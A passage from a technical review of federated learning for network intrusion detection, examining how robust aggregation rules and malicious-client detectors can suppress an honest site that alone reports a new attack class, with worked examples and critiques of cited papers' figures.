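The zone takes a weighted sum of the three signals and labels the traffic as an attack if the total passes a threshold. It trains its adapters on these pseudo-labels and shares the adapters with the other zones through the server.

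Pasdar and colleagues present the best version's 83.2% accuracy as accuracy on unseen attacks. Their table of the zones' traffic lists about 178,000 records, of which 108 belong to the three withheld families. If the test has the same mix, missing all 108 would lower accuracy by 0.06 points. They give no separate score for the withheld families, so it is unclear whether the system detected them. The system missed about a third of attacks overall.

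The combination also limits the autoencoder's signal, which is the best suited to detecting unseen attacks. In the best version, the threshold requires support from at least two of the three components, so an attack that both classifiers label normal goes unreported, however high the autoencoder's anomaly score.

In a second test, the researchers added traffic from another dataset and withheld six more attack families. The best accuracy was 71.6%, but the withheld attacks again made up less than 1% of the records. In both tests, the researchers distributed the withheld families over the four zones from the start of deployment, so no family started in one zone and spread to the others.

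### Recognising an attack from its description

In *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection* (2026), Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues try to name unseen attacks as well as detect them. They replace examples of an attack with written descriptions of the attacker's goals, the visible symptoms and the method. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B) turn these descriptions into vectors, and the average of the three vectors is the attack's prototype $z_a$.

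The clients jointly train a matrix $W$ that maps the features $x$ of their traffic close to the right prototype. To classify new traffic, the system picks the attack whose prototype is closest in direction to $Wx$. It can pick a "zero-day" attack, which here means one without training examples at any client, but only if someone has already written a description of it. If an attack has no description, the system labels it as the described attack with the closest prototype.

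To flag such cases, the system computes a risk score:

$$\text{ZDS} = \lambda D_a + (1-\lambda)(1-\cos(Wx, z_a))$$

$D_a$ measures how much the three language models' vectors differ for the chosen attack. In the experiments, it varied only between 0.00109 and 0.00116. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this variation could change the score by less than 0.00004, so in practice the score depends almost entirely on the cosine.

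Jamshidi and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy on unseen attacks, against 61.3% for an ordinary classifier trained with FedAvg. It is unclear what these figures measure. An ordinary classifier has no output for an unseen attack, so it should score 0% at naming one, as the local models did in the PROTEAN test. The 61.3% must therefore count something else, perhaps known attacks or any alarm. They don't say which dataset they used or which attacks they withheld, and they report average cosine similarities of 1.47 and 1.12, although a cosine can't exceed 1. These results are not good evidence that using descriptions works, though the idea is promising because a security bulletin often appears before most sites have examples.

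### From one site to many

None of these experiments follows a new attack as it spreads. *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* comes closest in its timing, and PROTEAN comes closest in its uneven distribution of attacks. Ur Rehman and colleagues write that new classes "may initially appear only on a small subset of clients" and spread later, but they leave this case to future work. *Adaptive and Proximal Federated Optimization for Transferable Network Intrusion Detection* (October 2026) still describes trained detectors as struggling with attack classes absent from their training data.

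The existing timeline would need only modest changes. A new attack family could go to one client in its first period, two in the next and all five after that, and the model would gain an output row when the family first appears. If the clients had equal amounts of data and dilution were the only obstacle, a parameter would get 96% of the way to its target in 15 rounds. Suppression would therefore be the main obstacle, as it probably was for the LDAP attack in Datta and Imtiaz's experiment.

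The choice of attack family would also affect the test's difficulty. If any alarm counted as a success, DDoS attacks would be too easy to detect after DoS attacks. MQTT attacks, introduced last, would be harder, especially if the first client to encounter them had 20 examples instead of 2,000. The main result should be the F1 score for the new family, measured after every round on traffic like that of the clients that haven't encountered it yet.

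## Telling a new class from a poisoned update

Most of the methods so far trust a client that reports a new class. A server can't always do that, because some clients may be faulty or under an attacker's control. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that a single such client can shift an ordinary average by any amount. Many servers therefore use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of updates that differ greatly from the rest. But an honest client that is the only one with examples of a new class of attack also sends an update that differs from the rest.

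### One holder among ten clients

*As an illustration*, suppose ten clients train a new output row. The holder raises one of the row's weights by 1. The other nine have no examples, and each lowers it by 0.05. The mean change is

$$\frac{1 - 9 \times 0.05}{10} = +0.055$$

so FedAvg moves the weight slowly in the right direction. The median is −0.05, so the weight falls exactly as it would if the holder had the same data as everyone else.

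A server computes the median or the trimmed mean separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. To tolerate $f$ hostile clients among $n$, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest total. With $f = 1$, the holder's total in the example is $7 \times 1.05^2 \approx 7.7$, while every other client's is zero. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

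The table shows how each rule would change the weight.

| Rule | One holder sends +1 | Four holders send +1 | Six holders send +1 | One hostile client sends +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.055 | +0.37 | +0.58 | +99.96 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.05 | +0.34 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| Median | −0.05 | −0.05 | +1 | −0.05 |
| Krum | −0.05 | −0.05 | +1 | −0.05 |

The last column shows why a server might want such a rule, and the first column shows its drawback. Dilution only delays a new class, but the median can block it permanently. In the example of 1,000 sites, the ten sites that have the new class can never make up half of the 50 participants in a round, so the median would always exclude their contribution.

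In a large network, the holder's update might not stand out under Krum, because the new row is a tiny part of that update. But Krum selects only one client's update per round, so the holder's would seldom be chosen even if it looked ordinary.

*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing these rules, acknowledges that honest updates can differ widely when clients have different data. It offers methods that make the updates more alike before the server combines them. One replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. In the example, averaging groups of nine would change the holder's value from 1 to 0.067 and leave the others at −0.05, so the median would still be −0.05. Averaging random pairs, a method called bucketing, would give one pair a value of 0.475 and the other four −0.05, so the median would again be −0.05.

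### Rare attacks under privacy noise

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) used the median on network traffic in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*. Their dataset, UNSW-NB15, has about 175,000 records and nine categories of attack, all present from the start. Ten clients trained with differential privacy, where a smaller privacy budget ($\varepsilon$) means more noise.

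The F1 score fell from 0.954 without privacy noise to 0.738 with strong noise ($\varepsilon = 1$). The detection rate of the worst-detected attack category, divided by that of the best-detected one, fell from 0.750 to 0.205. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model caught 52.5% of the "Shellcode" attacks and only 20% of the "Worms". At $\varepsilon = 3$, it caught at least 80% of the Worms.

For these figures, the researchers adjusted the learning rate to the noise. With a fixed learning rate, the F1 at $\varepsilon = 1$ was only 0.007. Tory and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake the effect of a badly chosen setting for a fundamental conflict between privacy and detecting rare attacks.

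The results for Worms rest on five examples, so a detection rate of 20% means one was detected. Detecting one more would have doubled the ratio to about 0.41. The ratio was 0.41 in a run where 40% of the clients trained on inverted labels, but this is more likely to be chance than a benefit of the attack. The paper describes the five examples as spread over the ten clients, but the percentages beside the class counts imply a total of about 17,500 records, so the five are probably test examples.

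The experiment also provides little evidence about a client that alone holds a new class, because the researchers split the data evenly at random among the clients. Every run in the main experiment used the median, so the results don't isolate its effect. The F1 of 0.954 without noise suggests the median does little harm when all clients have similar data.

Tory and colleagues hypothesize that noise makes honest updates for rare attacks look more like hostile ones, so the median is more likely to remove them. The ten-client example suggests a simpler explanation, that the noise itself hides the class. If every client added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the holder's value would no longer always be the highest, and the median would average about +0.04, close to the mean without noise. The median would therefore remove less of the holder's contribution than it does without noise, but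 it would vary by about 0.37 from round to round.

Robust aggregation can also protect a rare class when there are real attackers. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested this for banking and healthcare:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| FedAvg, under attack | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Robust aggregation, under attack | 0.767 | 0.393 |
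| Robust aggregation with privacy noise, under attack | 0.651 | 0.119 |

The FedAvg model almost stopped detecting the minority class when under attack, and robust aggregation recovered about half of the lost F1. Adding noise then removed most of that gain. The benefit of robust aggregation shrank further at privacy budgets below about 10. The paper attributes this to noise changing the order of the values, which the trimmed mean relies on.

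### Classes lost without any attacker

*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) isolates the effect of the rule by comparing several rules on the same unevenly divided data, with no hostile clients and no privacy noise. For the two image datasets, it uses 100 clients and the two-class split from McMahan and colleagues' test. Every class is present from the start, and about 20 clients hold each one.

The table gives percentages. "Largest class loss" is the biggest drop in accuracy on any one class compared with ordinary averaging. The last column shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of three attacks, after 15 hostile clients joined the 100 honest ones.

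| Rule | Digits, accuracy | Digits, largest class loss | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, largest class loss | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90.7 | – | 70.2 | – | 10.0 |
| Median | 64.7 | 75.4 | 19.7 | 81.4 | 7.7 |
| Krum | 42.4 | 93.9 | 32.6 | 80.8 | 34.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3 | 20.1 | 69.7 | 9.4 | 54.8 |
| Lowest loss on server data | 88.9 | 24.8 | 69.4 | 7.3 | 23.3 |
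| BOBA | 90.5 | 4.5 | 69.6 | 2.6 | 68.2 |

The median and Krum lost whole classes even though about 20 clients held each class and there was no attack. Multi-Krum's loss is harder to see in overall accuracy, which on digits was only 1.4 points below averaging's, but accuracy on one digit fell by 20 points. A class held by only one client would presumably fare worse.

*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, concludes that rules based on the distance between updates assume similar data at every client and don't suit federations where the data differ. *KeTS* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing defences, which often classify honest but unusual clients as outliers.

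### What an honest update can look like

BOBA, the method in the last row, uses the fact that different labels make honest updates differ in a predictable way. Let $\gamma_z$ be the gradient for examples of class $z$ alone. If a share $p_{iz}$ of client $i$'s data belongs to class $z$, and each class looks the same everywhere, the client's expected gradient is

$$g_i = \sum_z p_{iz}\,\gamma_z$$

Every honest gradient is thus a mixture of the class gradients, with shares that are positive or zero and add up to 1. With three classes, the possible mixtures form a triangle whose corners are the three class gradients. BOBA checks whether a client's gradient could be such a mixture:

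1. With $c$ classes, the mixtures lie in a flat space of $c-1$ dimensions. The server looks for the flat space that best fits all but $f$ of the clients' gradients, where $f$ is the number of hostile clients it wants to tolerate. It then projects every gradient onto that space.
2. The server computes one gradient per class from a small dataset of its own, with 20 to 30 examples per class. These gradients are the corners.
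3. For each client, it solves for the shares $p_{iz}$. It rejects clients with a share below −0.5, which leaves some room for error, and averages the rest.

Suppose the corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A client at (0.3, 0.2) has shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, so the server accepts it. A client at (−2, 4) would need shares of −1, −2 and 4, so the server rejects it. A client at (0, 1) has only the third class. Krum might reject that client because no other client is near it, but BOBA accepts it.

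The server's own examples aren't enough to train a good model. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on them alone reached 23.4% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for BOBA. Both of BOBA's stages are also necessary. In a smaller test with two classes, accuracy under one attack was 93.0% with both stages, 85.5% without the first, and 39.4% without the second, which rejects abnormal clients.

### A class that the server's data lack

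Bao and He's server has examples of every class, but it wouldn't have any of a new attack. Their experiments don't test that case, but the result follows from the method. Suppose the new attack's gradient is (0.2, 0.3, 2), where the third coordinate is a direction that none of the old classes use. A client with half its data from the attack and half from the class at the origin sends (0.1, 0.15, 1). The server fits a two-dimensional space to the other clients' gradients and projects this one onto it, which leaves (0.1, 0.15). That matches a client whose data is split 75%, 10% and 15% among the old classes, so the server accepts the client as honest but deletes nearly everything its update contained about the attack.

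To prevent this, somebody would have to give the server a few examples of the attack, as in FedMADE. Even then, BOBA's guarantee requires every class to outweigh the hostile clients, because those clients could otherwise imitate or replace a class. So one honest holder of a class is too few if the server has to tolerate one hostile client.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that groups clients by how well their models perform on a trustworthy dataset at the server, so it needs only one honest client. But if that dataset lacks the new attack class, the server can check only what the model from a client with that class has forgotten, not whether it has learned something useful.

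### Synthetic data from the early rounds

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, replace the server's real examples with artificial ones. Their method, SafeFL, works as follows:

1. In the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group. It stores the resulting sequence of shared models.
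2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them for 15 steps changes one stored model into roughly the model from 15 rounds later.
3. In every later round, it measures the loss of each client's model on these examples. A high loss counts as suspicious.

One version, SafeFL-ML, keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The other, SafeFL-CL, groups clients with similar losses and keeps only the largest group.

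In SafeFL-CL's main tests, 30% of the clients were hostile. Half of each class's examples went to one group of clients and the rest went to the others, so no class was held by only one client. The paper's false positive and false negative columns appear to be swapped, because the overall accuracies fit only if they are. With the columns switched back, SafeFL-CL wrongly flagged at most 9% of the honest clients under any of the six attacks in the main comparison. When every client was honest, it flagged at most 2%, while two earlier detectors, FLAME and FLDetector, flagged between 32% and 48%.

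The results for SafeFL-ML are harder to accept. Dou and colleagues explain that its rule excludes about half of the clients in each round. With no hostile clients, it should therefore misjudge about half of them, but the reported share is between 1% and 8%.

### Would SafeFL flag the holder?

Dou and colleagues do not test a class that arrives later, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the first site meets the new attack in round 500. The server made its artificial examples hundreds of rounds earlier, so they contain nothing like the attack. Training on the attack raises the site's score for the new class, probably on some old inputs too. If the site's model now gives the new class a probability of 10% on the artificial examples and the old classes shrink in proportion, its loss rises by $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If the other clients' losses lie between 0.38 and 0.42, the site's loss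 would be about 0.5.

SafeFL-ML would then give the holder a weight of zero. SafeFL-CL would probably also exclude it, unless its grouping is coarse enough to put 0.5 with the rest. A holder that trained only briefly might pass, but the model would also learn less about the attack from it.

SafeFL ignores a flagged client for only one round, so the only client with the new attack class could try again, but it would fail the same test each time. Making new artificial examples would not help by itself, because the server derives them from the shared model's history, and that history can't include the new class while the server excludes that client.

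### Sudden changes in loss

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, monitor the training loss that each client reports. If client $i$ reports $\ell_i^{(t)}$ in round $t$, the relative change is

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \frac{\big|\ell_i^{(t)} - \ell_i^{(t-1)}\big|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags a client whose loss hardly changes while still high, since that client may not be training at all. For several rounds afterwards, the client's update counts for less.

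In the only experiment, five clients trained on handwritten digits for 20 rounds and one of them reported false losses. Accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with FedAvg. The paper doesn't give the thresholds. False losses alone could not have reduced FedAvg's accuracy, because FedAvg doesn't use reported losses. The hostile client must also have sent bad updates, or something else differed between the runs.

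*By inference again*, an honest holder would very likely trigger this alarm. Suppose its usual loss is 0.2, and the new attack makes up 10% of its data with a loss of 5 per example. Its average loss jumps to

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.68$$

which is a change of 240%. Even if the attack made up only 1% of the data, the loss would rise by 24%.

After the alarm, the server reduces the holder's weight. At a tenth of the normal weight, the holder's share among 50 participants would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The shared model would barely learn the attack, so the holder would report much the same high loss each round, and the server could then flag the holder for lack of progress. If the shared model learned the attack quickly, the drop in loss could trigger the alarm for sudden changes again.

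FedDrift interprets the same signal in the opposite way, treating a sharp rise in loss as a sign of new data and giving the client its own model. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, so loss monitoring would be more useful for deciding which clients to examine than whose updates to reduce.

### When the report is false

Class-Competence Aggregation and FedRAW have the opposite problem. They give the most influence to clients that report competence or rare labels that others lack, so a client can gain influence through false reports. The threat model in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes such attackers, which can send false losses along with false updates and cooperate with others. Huang and colleagues note a similar weakness in methods that try to make a model equally good for all clients. These methods give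 more weight to clients with high losses, so a false loss can distort training for the whole federation.

A claim to have found a new class is especially hard to check because the other clients have no examples that could contradict it, and nobody expects the current model to do well on the class. An honest mistake can do as much harm as a lie, since a site that mislabels traffic from a software update as an attack may send a well-trained output row for a class that should not exist.

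The server can limit the damage by restricting what a new class may change. Under FedRAW, a false report could give one client control over most of the model. If the server accepts only a new output row and keeps the backbone and the old rows as they are, it can undo a mistake by deleting that row. A new row with very large weights could still outscore the old classes on almost every input, so the server should also limit the size of its weights, for example to the largest size among the old rows.

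### Waiting for independent confirmation

None of these defences includes a way to investigate an unusual client before deciding what to do with its update. One option is to set the update aside until other clients report the same class. If at most $f$ clients are hostile, matching reports from $f+1$ clients guarantee that at least one of those clients is honest. An honest client could still be wrong, so this protects less well against shared mistakes than against lies.

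Like waiting for matching alarms, this delays adding the new class and never adds a class for an attack that targets only one organisation. The reports must also come from independent organisations, because one attacker may control several clients.

### Trying the class out first

The server can get some evidence sooner by sending the new row to other sites as a trial. Each site runs the row on its own traffic and counts how often the row would raise an alarm, but doesn't act on the results. A row is small, so a trial would use very little communication as long as the backbone stays the same.

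Sites without the attack can measure false alarms. If 50 sites each tested 2,000 typical connections and the row never raised an alarm, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. Some sites might report false results, and a few might really have the attack, so the server can take the median of the sites' alarm rates. The median works much better here than on the updates themselves, because nearly every site has ordinary traffic and should get a similar result.

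A row that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, so the server needs evidence that the row detects the attack. Only the holder has examples of the attack to test it on. The trial could also miss a backdoor, which Huang and colleagues describe as a hidden change that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer to inputs with a certain trigger but work normally on all others.

For a new class, the server needs to compare only two models, one with the class and one without. Measuring each client's contribution more generally would take much more computation. The simplest method compares the model with and without each client, which takes 51 evaluations for 50 clients. The Shapley value, a more thorough measure from game theory, considers every possible combination of clients. Huang and colleagues report that the computation it requires is proportional to $2^n$ for $n$ clients,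 which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 clients.

### Asking an analyst

An analyst can look at the suspicious connections and judge whether they are an attack, which no comparison of updates can do. But if the analyst works for the holder, the server still has to trust the holder, while an outside analyst would need to see the traffic that the federation was meant to keep private. As a practical compromise, the holder might show a few examples to a body that all members trust, such as a national cybersecurity agency.

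Running the trial first would also save analysts time, because they could skip rows that raise alarms on ordinary traffic everywhere. Without it, at half an hour each, the 59 alarms in the earlier example would take about 30 hours for each check of the federation.

Secure aggregation interferes with most of these checks, because Krum, BOBA, SafeFL and the median in its usual form all need access to individual updates. Bhaskar and colleagues note this tension between privacy and detecting hostile clients. The server could keep secure aggregation for ordinary training and ask a client that reports a new class to submit its output row separately. The server would then learn which client has the attack, but the rest of that client's update could stay hidden.
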